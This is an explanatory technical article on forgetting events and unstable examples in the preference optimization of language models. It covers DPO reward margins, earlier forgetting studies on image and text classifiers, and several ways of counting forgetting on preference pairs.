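# Forgetting events and unstable examples in the preference optimization of language models

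## What does it mean for a model to forget an example during preference training?

A forgetting event occurs when a model gets a training example right at one measurement and wrong at the next. The term comes from research on image classifiers. In preference optimization, a stage of language model training, each example is a pair of answers to the same request, one of which a person, or another model standing in for a person, picked as better. The model gets the example right when it favours that answer.

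### From preference pairs to a reward model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a large body of text. After this stage, the model can continue a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Asked for the capital of France, it might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of quiz questions is a likely continuation (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the next-token objective but train the model on examples of good answers until it answers as an assistant would.

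This kind of fine-tuning gives the model answers to imitate, but no information about which of two decent answers is better. For that, developers need comparisons. In an example from Lambert, someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A blunt reply says they will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two main points, and resting. If an annotator picks the warmer reply, the prompt and the two replies form a preference pair, with the warm reply labelled chosen and the blunt one rejected.

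Real datasets hold tens of thousands of these pairs, sometimes around a million. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for later work. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

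Training needs a rule that connects these choices to numbers, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, r, and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

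The assumption is convenient, but a single score per response can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. The score difference between a blunt reply and a warm one is zero whether the public is evenly split over which it wants or nobody much cares. This distinction will matter a good deal when we ask whether a pair touches on contested values.

A reward model learns these scores from preference pairs. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores much lower. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models trained on preferences from some of their annotators predicted those annotators' preferences 72.4% of the time, and the preferences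 of annotators left out of training 69.6% of the time.

Developers can then use the reward model for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is only a proxy for the annotators' judgments, and it is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty, and a large β keeps the model close to the reference model.

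### DPO and the reward margin

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the reinforcement-learning objective just described, reward minus β times drift, and used a known result about its solution. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, the best possible π gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(response) × exp(r(response)/β). This is the reference model with high-reward responses scaled up.

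The useful step is to run this backwards. If the rewards determine the best model, then a model also determines the rewards for which it would be best:

r(response) = β log(π(response) / π₀(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very hard to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible response. Fortunately the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. Only quantities that anyone can read off the two models remain:

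reward margin = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

DPO loss = −log σ(reward margin)

The reward margin is β times how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the warm reply by 2 and lowered that of the blunt reply by 4, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6. The implied probability that a judge prefers the warm reply is then about 65%.

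Training begins with π equal to π₀. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the reward margin is therefore zero for every pair in the dataset, whatever probabilities the model gives the two responses. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) report a margin of 0.000 for their untrained model, and an accuracy of 50% because they give ties half credit. The margin measures change since the start of preference training, so a pair can have a positive margin even though the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. This is one reason researchers have more than one way of scoring a pair as correct.

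The loss also weights pairs differently as training goes on. Apart from the constant β, each pair's weight in an update is σ(−reward margin), which is one half at the start, close to one when the margin is strongly negative, and close to zero when it is large and positive. Updates therefore concentrate on pairs where the rejected response currently has the higher reward.

According to Lambert, reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better than DPO in direct comparisons, but developers of leading models still widely use DPO and similar methods because they are simple. DPO is also useful for studying forgetting because its preference pairs stay fixed, which lets a researcher rescore every pair at any point in training.

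### Learning events and forgetting events

The basic definitions come from *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018), which studied image classifiers. At each measurement, an example scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 otherwise. A change from 0 to 1 is a learning event, and a change from 1 to 0 is a forgetting event.

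Strictly, the definition requires measuring after every update to the model, which would take far too much compute. Toneva and colleagues checked each image only when it came up in training, so their counts are lower bounds. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) applies the same idea to text classifiers, measuring once per epoch (a full pass through the data). For preference pairs, a natural place to measure is at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

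If a DPO run saves eight checkpoints, we can count the presentation pair from earlier as correct at each checkpoint where its reward margin is positive.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Event | – | learning | – | forgetting | learning | forgetting | learning | – |

The pair goes through three learning events and two forgetting events. Because it ends up correct, testing only the final model would not distinguish it from a pair that became correct at checkpoint 2 and stayed correct. Testing a few more checkpoints might not reveal the forgetting either, since checkpoints 1, 3 and 8 alone give 0, 1, 1, which shows no forgetting.

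A pair like this one, which the model repeatedly learns and forgets in one training run, is an unstable example. An unforgettable example is one that the model learns at some point and never afterwards gets wrong. A pair that reads 0 at all eight checkpoints also has no forgetting events, but Toneva and colleagues exclude such examples from the unforgettable ones because the model never learned them. Pairs with zero forgetting events can therefore include both those a model learns most easily and those it never learns.

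The word "forgetting" is also stronger than the definition requires, because nothing has to vanish from the model. A drop in the reward margin from 0.02 to −0.01 is a forgetting event and counts as much as a drop from 2 to −1.

Comparing a model's average accuracy at two checkpoints does not show how many pairs it has forgotten, because newly correct pairs may offset the lost ones. If a model has 600 of 1,000 pairs right at one checkpoint and 650 at the next, it may have gained 50 pairs and lost none, or gained 150 and lost 100. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about before-and-after accuracy in general.

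### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

Machine-learning researchers already used the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a large loss of earlier skill when a model trains on a new task. The usual explanation is that the new examples have little in common with the old ones, so updates that fit the new data can destroy what the model learned before. Inspired by this problem, Toneva and colleagues asked whether something similar happens when the task stays the same. In example forgetting, the model trains on a single dataset and loses and relearns individual examples, even though its average score may rise throughout.

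Preference training can cause either kind of loss. Bhandari and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on pairs about helpfulness, then on pairs about harmlessness. The model had a positive margin on 66.1% of the helpfulness pairs in their test set after the first stage and 55.4% after the second, with ties counted as half. The harmlessness training caused this loss, which the researchers call partial rather than catastrophic because the model remained above its 50% starting point.

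The same notation can describe forgetting during further training on the same data and forgetting after a move to something new. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also defines forgetting as a change from 1 to 0 on a single item, but it compares the model before and after an entire stage of training. To interpret such a change, a reader needs to know what training happened between the two measurements.

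### What counts as correct

For a preference pair, "correct" means only that the model agrees with the recorded label, which is somebody's judgement. Labels on photographs are mostly true because they record facts, such as whether the picture shows a truck, though they are occasionally wrong.

People often differ in these judgements. The annotators whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of "human values". Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the great majority of datasets either use a single rater or publish only the combined verdict. In a combined verdict, a pair that split ten raters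 six to four can look the same as one on which all ten agreed.

Sometimes no person chose the preferred response. Lambert notes that most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now use a strong model to choose it. For two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family, so the label depends on which model wrote the text. That label is probably a decent guide to quality, but it's hard to see how it could reflect a conflict of values.

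A forgetting event appears in the training record as a 1 followed by a 0, whether or not the model has got worse. Suppose the model switches from preferring the warm reply in the presentation pair to preferring the blunt one. If nearly everyone would want the warm reply, the model has got worse. If the annotator meant to choose the blunt reply but clicked the wrong button, the pair contains label noise, and the model has moved closer to what the annotator intended. If another annotator would sincerely have picked the blunt reply, there may be no mistake at all.

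The definitions of forgetting and instability do not imply that unstable pairs mark contested or ambiguous human values, or that alignment learned late in training is insecure. The first idea is plausible, because if annotators disagree about bluntness, similar pairs in the dataset will carry opposite labels, and training on one could undo what the model learned from another. But a pair that is merely difficult might flip just as often. The second idea is untested, because a pair the model gets right only near the end of training goes through few further updates, too few to show whether the model would forget it after many more. Direct evidence on preference pairs is thin. Much of what researchers know about forgetting comes from image and text classifiers or from reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where the question of whose preference a label records rarely arises.

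## What did earlier research find about examples that classifiers forget?

Models tend to forget several kinds of examples. The best evidence on which kinds comes from the experiments below, although they used image and text classifiers rather than preference pairs.

### Forgetting in image classifiers

Toneva and colleagues trained neural networks on three collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST contains the same digits with their pixels rearranged in the same way for every image, which destroys local shapes such as the bar of a 7. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal.

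For each image, the researchers' program recorded whether the model had classified it correctly the last time and how many times the model had forgotten it. The program updated both records whenever the image came up in training. To rank the images, the researchers treated those the model never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely many times.

Five training runs used different random seeds, which changed the network's starting weights and the order of the images. Harder datasets had more forgetting. The images that were unforgettable in all five runs made up 91.7% of MNIST, 75.3% of permuted MNIST and 31.3% of CIFAR-10.

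The counts reflected more than noise. Across ten seeds, the number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 0.892 between runs. When the researchers split the ten runs into two groups of five and summed each group's counts, the correlation rose to 0.976. As a control, they replaced the real updates with random ones of similar size, made by shuffling the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights). Random updates caused at most two forgetting events per image, and usually fewer than one.

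On CIFAR-10, the more often the model forgot an image, the larger the margin by which it was wrong when it did so (a rank correlation of −0.74, negative because the margin of a wrong answer is a negative number). High forgetting counts were therefore mostly not due to images being close to the line between right and wrong, where even a tiny dip counts as forgetting.

The unforgettable photographs tended to be obvious, such as a plane in a clear sky. The most forgotten had unusual features, such as a truck against a brown background. Toneva and colleagues suspected that wrong labels would have a similar effect, so they randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained again. The most forgotten images had changed labels, and none of the mislabelled images was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels. But the researchers saw much the same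 pattern when they kept the original labels and added heavy visual noise to 20% of the images. A high forgetting count can therefore come from a wrong label, an unreadable picture or an unusual but correctly labelled example.

In the experiments, images that the model first classified correctly later in training tended to have more forgetting events, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.56. This doesn't show that learning an image late causes the model to forget it, because a difficult image may be both slow to learn and easy to forget.

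Another experiment tested how training on one group of images affects accuracy on the other. The researchers took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events and 5,000 forgettable images, meaning those with at least one, and trained a network on each set in turn, for 20 epochs at a time. Training only on the forgettable images reduced accuracy on the others only slightly, but accuracy on the forgettable images fell much further when the network trained only on the images with no forgetting events. This drop was also larger than the one that occurred when the researchers divided the images at random.

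This suggested that a model might not need the unforgettable images. Toneva and colleagues removed images in order, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained from scratch each time. They could drop 30% of CIFAR-10, 50% of permuted MNIST and 80% of MNIST while keeping about the same test accuracy, whereas removing CIFAR-10 images at random quickly lowered it. They also removed CIFAR-10 images in blocks of 5,000. For most of the range, removing a more forgotten block reduced accuracy more. The trend reversed for the most forgotten blocks, which suggests that some of those images were making the model worse. The researchers thought these might be outliers or mislabelled images.

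### Forgetting in text classifiers

Toneva and colleagues took the stability of their counts as a sign that forgetting depends more on the data than on details of training. On text, the amount of forgetting also depends heavily on the model. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* compares three models on finding names of people, places and organisations. On a standard dataset, a bi-LSTM, an older kind of network, forgot 78% of the examples it had learned at least once. BERT, an early transformer language model, forgot 10% when it started from random weights and 3% when it had been pre-trained on a large body of text. On a biomedical dataset, the figures were 99%, 26% and 17%.

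The comparison between the two BERTs is the cleanest because only the pre-training differs. Preference optimization also starts from a pre-trained model, so counts from image networks that began with random weights may be a poor guide to how much forgetting it produces. Still, *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models that write out answers do forget, and that on reasoning problems with checkable answers they can alternate between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next.

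The text examples that classifiers forget are often ones on which a shortcut fails. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, studied MNLI, a dataset in which a model must classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A sentence that follows from another tends to share words with it, so a model can do well by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on a pair like "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president".

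The researchers trained a simple model that ignores word order and collected its forgettable examples, meaning those it forgot or never learned. In MNLI as a whole, word overlap between the two sentences was higher when the second followed from the first than when it didn't (0.33 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). Among the forgettable examples, overlap was instead lower when the second sentence followed from the first (0.26 against 0.30).

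They then trained BERT on all of MNLI and gave it extra training on these 63,390 forgettable examples. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS, a test with many examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Extra training on the same number of random examples raised it only to 63.6%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions fell slightly with the forgettable examples, from 84.4% to 83.1%.

The removal result did not carry over to text. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT only on the 17,748 examples that were forgettable for BERT itself, its accuracy on MNLI was under 50%, compared with 74.7% for a random set of the same size. Size alone therefore can't explain the failure, although this was a much harsher cut than on CIFAR-10. BERT's forgettable examples were less than 5% of the dataset, while more than two-thirds of CIFAR-10 was forgettable in at least one run. Forgettable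 examples seem to be useful when added to ordinary ones but a poor replacement for them.

### Data maps

A forgetting count throws away everything except the changes from right to wrong. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, kept the probabilities instead. After each epoch e they recorded p(e), the probability that the model gave to an example's recorded label. Over E epochs they computed the average and the standard deviation:

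confidence = (1/E) × Σ p(e)

variability = √[ (1/E) × Σ (p(e) − confidence)² ]

Suppose a question has two possible answers, so that the model is right whenever p is above 0.5. Four examples over six epochs might look like this:

| Probability of the recorded label | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 every time | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 every time | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 |
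| 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 3 |

Confidence separates the first two examples, and variability separates the last two. The forgetting count does neither.

A data map plots every example by its confidence and variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four text datasets using RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, and named three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, and they were the majority. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Ambiguous examples have high variability. The name "ambiguous" is a little misleading, because the model's predictions can vary on an example that people find clear. The Alignment Data Map later adapted the idea to preference data.

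Mislabelled examples mostly ended up in the hard-to-learn region. The researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence and only somewhat towards high variability. A simple detector using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly on a test set, while one using only variability scored 70% on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. A model can therefore consistently disagree with a wrong label, with little or no switching back and forth.

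The ambiguous region was the most useful for training. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 86.0% for the full dataset and 85.6% for a random third. That test has only 424 questions, so the advantage over the full dataset is about seven questions. The gain was similar (83.9% against 81.7%) on a much larger test, with over 5,000 questions about whether a sentence answers a question. Choosing a third of WinoGrande by forgetting events gave 84.8% on the small test, slightly below random selection, though again by only a few questions.

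Here too, difficult examples alone were not enough. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of the training set, it did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples made training work again.

### Training on a second half of the data

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, wanted to distinguish examples that are hard for different reasons. A mislabelled example has the wrong category. A rare example has the right category but belongs to a group with few members in the dataset. A complex example belongs to a group that is harder to learn because it requires more data or a more elaborate rule, even if the group is common. Ambiguous examples, in the everyday sense, have more than one reasonable label.

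The researchers split the dataset into two random halves and train a model on the first until it gets every example right. They then train it only on the second half, while still testing it on the first. The second-split forgetting time of a first-half example is the epoch from which the model always gets it wrong.

If the first half contains a photograph of a frog labelled "truck", the model can memorise that label, but training on the many similar frogs labelled "frog" in the second half quickly makes it forget. The model forgets a rare example slowly because the second half contains no similar examples that directly contradict what it learned. For a complex example, the second half contains more correctly labelled members of the same group, so training continues to reinforce the pattern the model needs.

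Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear model with two categories, written as y = +1 and y = −1. Example i has features xᵢ, and the model is right when yᵢ(w · xᵢ) is positive, where w is the list of weights. Training on the second half adds a weighted sum of that half's examples to w, with every weight βⱼ at least zero. The score of an example from the first half therefore changes by

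change in score of i = Σ βⱼ × yᵢyⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the second half. The product xᵢ · xⱼ is large for similar examples and near zero for unrelated ones. For the mislabelled frog, many second-half examples are similar but have the opposite label, so yᵢyⱼ is −1 and the score falls. For a rare example the products are close to zero, and its score drifts only through random noise. With unlimited training, the second half swamps whatever the model learned from the first, and its answer on the rare example becomes roughly a coin toss. For a complex example, the similar examples share its label and push the score up. The proof assumes an idealised dataset, with one mislabelled and one rare example in the first half and none in the second.

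Experiments on images supported much of this. The researchers combined MNIST digits with more complex photographs from CIFAR-10 and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. Many correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as the mislabelled images, but the model forgot the mislabelled images much sooner once training moved to the second half of the data. The evidence on rare examples is weaker. In a dataset with groups of unequal size, the model learned small groups later, but second-split forgetting time had little relation to group size. Slow forgetting of rare examples appeared clearly only in artificial data and in the theory.

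The same paper compares ways of finding mislabelled images. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The combined method uses both how late the model learned an image and how soon the model forgot it.

| Dataset | Number of forgetting events | Share of epochs correct in first half | Second-split forgetting time | Combined |
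|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

The forgetting count did badly, and on two of these datasets mislabelled images tended to have fewer forgetting events than clean ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Toneva and colleagues. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model may learn mislabelled images so late that it has little time left to forget them. The length of training may also matter, since Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, while Maini and colleagues stopped after 100, or sooner if the model had five perfect epochs.

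Second-split forgetting was not always the best single detector either, since counting how often the model was right during the first half worked better on CIFAR-100. The second half makes it possible to separate examples that look equally difficult at first. An image that the model learns late and then forgets quickly is probably mislabelled, while one that it learns late and remembers is more likely to be correctly labelled but difficult. This difference matters when cleaning a dataset. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, removing the images that the model learned last hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing those it forgot first did less harm than random removal, and improved accuracy when some labels were wrong.

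Maini and colleagues also tried the method on text, training BERT to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They list ten sentences that the model forgot by the third epoch of training on the second half of the data, and all ten have the wrong label. One of them, "Lacks depth", is labeled positive. This is encouraging, but ten sentences can't show how often the method would be wrong.

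The model also quickly forgot some correctly labelled images. After learning to tell horses from planes, it soon forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, which suggests that it relied on the background. These images resemble the MNLI examples that break the word-overlap shortcut. The method also depends on the size of the training updates. If they are very small, the model can learn the second half without forgetting any of the first, and if they are very large, it may forget nearly everything.

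### Mistakes and sincere disagreement

Most of these tests used wrong labels that researchers had assigned at random. Real datasets also contain labels on which people sincerely disagree, and a model's behaviour in training partly reflects this. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their data map of SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with the votes of several annotators per example. Annotators often disagreed on examples where the model had low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about disagreement, so the examples in this dataset on which the model wavered were not especially the ones people disagreed on.

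Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, found the same link between model confidence and annotator agreement in three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. The correlations were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45, even though the models were trained on only one combined label per post. They argue that researchers have been too quick to treat low-confidence examples as mislabelled, when many are posts on which people disagree. Correlations of this size are too weak to identify those posts.

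In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether training behaviour can separate errors from disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, and many pairs still had more than one valid label.

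The researchers then ranked the labels by how suspicious they looked and scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the real errors come near the top. A random order scored 14.7. Confidence from a data map scored 22.8 and variability 22.3, both only modestly better than chance. Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them scored 40.8, and using confidence to break ties in that ranking gave the best score, 50.4. Confidence therefore worked well only as a supplement to the annotator count, which is unavailable for most preference datasets because they publish just one verdict per pair.

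## How are forgetting events counted on preference pairs?

An image classifier outputs a label that is either right or wrong, but a language model's text doesn't directly show which of the two recorded responses in a preference pair the model favours. Researchers have to work this out from the model's probabilities or from the answers it writes. They can do so in at least four ways, which can give different results on whether the model has forgotten a pair.

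### Four definitions of "correct"

Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if its reward margin is positive, meaning that training has moved the model towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Ranking accuracy counts a pair as correct if the model gives the chosen response the higher probability, regardless of the reference model.

Ranking accuracy has a problem with length, because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. A third definition therefore divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, and counts the pair as correct if the result is positive:

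length-normalized margin = log π(chosen) / tokens in chosen − log π(rejected) / tokens in rejected

The fourth definition uses the model's own answer to the prompt instead of the recorded responses. A judge or an automatic checker decides whether that answer is good enough.

The first three can give different results on the same pair. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 40.

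| | Reference model | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen | −80 | −78 | −82 |
| Log-probability of rejected | −70 | −72 | −71 |
| Reward margin | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Chosen minus rejected | −10 | −6 | −11 |
| Length-normalized margin | +0.42 | +0.50 | +0.41 |

At checkpoint A, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2, so the reward margin is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4. At checkpoint B, the chosen response is 2 below its starting log-probability and the rejected one is 1 below, so the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 1) = −0.1. This change from a positive to a negative margin is a forgetting event under reward accuracy. It is not one under ranking accuracy, where the pair is wrong at both checkpoints, or under the length-normalized margin, where it is right at both.

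Reward and ranking accuracy disagree here because the reference model favours the rejected response by 10. Training has to close that gap before the ranking is correct, which takes a reward margin of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Conversely, if the reference model strongly favours the chosen response, the reward margin can turn negative while the ranking stays correct.

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive text sampled from the model itself, not from its ratio to a reference model. They are also wary of length normalization, since it's unclear how to sample from length-normalized probabilities. On one dataset, four preference-trained models ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly with length normalization and 40–42% without it. Part of this gap may be because chosen responses are usually longer.

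Reward accuracy and the average reward margin can move in opposite directions, even though both summarize the same margins. Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The second stage cut reward accuracy on the helpfulness pairs from 67.3% to 57.4%, but the average reward margin on those pairs rose from 0.622 to 1.230, and the length-normalized margin rose on 51.3% of them. Large gains on some pairs can raise the average while the margins on many others fall below zero. The researchers treated the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of lost helpfulness, which seems right if the goal is to count forgotten pairs.

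Judging the model's own answers is closer to what users care about. A checker can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one. For open-ended prompts, a person or another model compares the new answer with a baseline, and the model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. But judging new answers doesn't test the recorded pair, since a model could write something better than both responses in it.

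Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy during a DPO run, along with the win rate of the model's answers as scored by an automated judge based on GPT-4. Both rose early in training. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, so a log of ranking accuracy from that period would mostly show progress.

### Taking the measurements

Toneva and colleagues checked each example whenever it came up in training. This doesn't work for a single-epoch DPO run, because each pair comes up only once and one measurement can't show a change. Researchers instead need to score a fixed set of pairs at every checkpoint.

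The reference model used for scoring also has to stay fixed. Bhandari and colleagues trained in two stages, using the model from the end of the first stage as the reference for the second, but they always evaluated against the original model. If they had switched the evaluation reference too, every reward margin would have returned to zero at the start of the second stage and would no longer have reflected what the model learned in the first.

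The interval between checkpoints limits how many forgetting events can be counted. A pair can have at most four recorded events across eight checkpoints and at most one across three. Counts from two runs are therefore hard to compare unless their checkpoints are equally far apart.

Small movements around zero can instead inflate the count. Scoring a fixed response involves no random sampling, but a margin near zero may change sign after almost any update. One remedy is to count a pair as learned only when its margin rises above 0.2 and as forgotten only when it falls below −0.2. The pair in the table would then still count as learned at checkpoint B. The meaning of any such threshold depends on β, since a margin of 0.2 corresponds to a change of 2 in the log-probability gap if β is 0.1 and 20 if β is 0.01.

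Generated answers add sampling noise, because the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* removes this noise with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. However, a slight change in the weights can still alter an early token and lead to a different answer.

Another option is to sample many answers and test whether the success rate has changed by more than chance would explain. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, do this for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, they pool the correct answers from two neighbouring checkpoints and calculate how unevenly chance alone would divide them. They count a decline only if it is larger than 95% of the changes that chance would produce. With 160 answers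 per checkpoint and a success rate near one half, the rate has to fall by more than about 11 percentage points.

A single run also can't show whether instability comes from the pair itself or from the order of the training data. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ran DPO ten times on each of four models, varying the random seed and the training data. They scored only held-out pairs, because a training pair's score depends partly on how recently the model trained on it.

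When a model gets a training pair right and then wrong, it has lost something it was directly taught, but with a held-out pair it has lost something it had inferred from other pairs. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting on training examples, so a count on held-out pairs is not a straightforward replication of their work.

### Measures that keep more detail

Several measures record more than a forgetting count does, and most of them were designed for purposes other than counting forgetting.

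The learned step, which Gao and colleagues use to rank pairs by difficulty, is the earliest training step after which the reward margin stays above a threshold δ:

learned step = min { s : reward margin at step t > δ for every t > s }

They set δ to 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60% that a judge prefers the chosen response. Their main experiments used a β of 0.01, so training has to widen the log-probability gap by 40 to reach a margin of 0.4. With the β of 0.1 in the example above, widening it by 4 would be enough.

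The learned step doesn't distinguish slow learning from late forgetting. Suppose one pair first passes the threshold at step 900, while another passes it at step 100 and stays above it except for a brief dip at step 900. Both have a learned step of about 900. Read literally, the formula also assigns the last step of the run to a pair that never stays above the threshold, which is the same value it gives a pair learned at the last moment. The measure also takes a lot of compute, since it requires scoring every pair after every update.

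Shen and colleagues start from the success probability m(q, t), the chance that the model at checkpoint t answers prompt q correctly. They write m*(q, t) for the highest success probability the model has reached on that prompt so far. Three measures follow:

total variation of q = Σ |m(q, t) − m(q, t−1)|

attained gain = average over prompts of [m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)]

unrecovered loss = average over prompts of [m*(q, t) − m(q, t)]

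Total variation is the sum of all rises and falls in accuracy. Attained gain is how far accuracy rose from its starting point to its best, and unrecovered loss is how far it has since fallen from that best. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the overall change in accuracy.

A prompt might have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 at five checkpoints. Its total variation is then 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8. If the probability only rose or only fell, the total variation couldn't exceed 1, so it must have done both. The attained gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the unrecovered loss is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show the gain minus the loss, an improvement of 0.4. The unrecovered loss doesn't include the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 because the model later recovered from it.

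The temporal forgetting score, from *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at some checkpoint and incorrectly at the last one. The same paper defines the ever correct score as the share answered correctly at any checkpoint, so

temporal forgetting score = ever correct score − final accuracy

Shen and colleagues point out that the temporal forgetting score is a special case of unrecovered loss in which every success probability is either 0 or 1. In that case, total variation is the number of learning and forgetting events combined. The presentation pair described earlier, with results of 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, has a total variation of 5 but adds nothing to the temporal forgetting score, because its final result is correct. An unstable pair can therefore have no unrecovered loss, and a pair with a large unrecovered loss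 may have had only one drop in its success probability.

These formulas could also be applied to preference pairs by replacing m with σ(reward margin), the probability implied by the reward margin. This would measure how far the model's preference moves, but not whether its written answers change.

### How much forgetting chance can produce

Random guessing can look like a lot of learning and forgetting. If a model guesses independently on a four-option question at each of eight checkpoints, it has a 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, chance of being right at least once. Subtracting its 25% accuracy at the last checkpoint gives a temporal forgetting score of about 65%. It also averages 1.3 forgetting events per question.

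Real models should do less of this, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are likely to repeat the same guess. Lucky guesses are also much rarer when the model must write a number than when it picks from four options. Still, the calculation shows why a high ever-correct score is weak evidence on multiple-choice questions.

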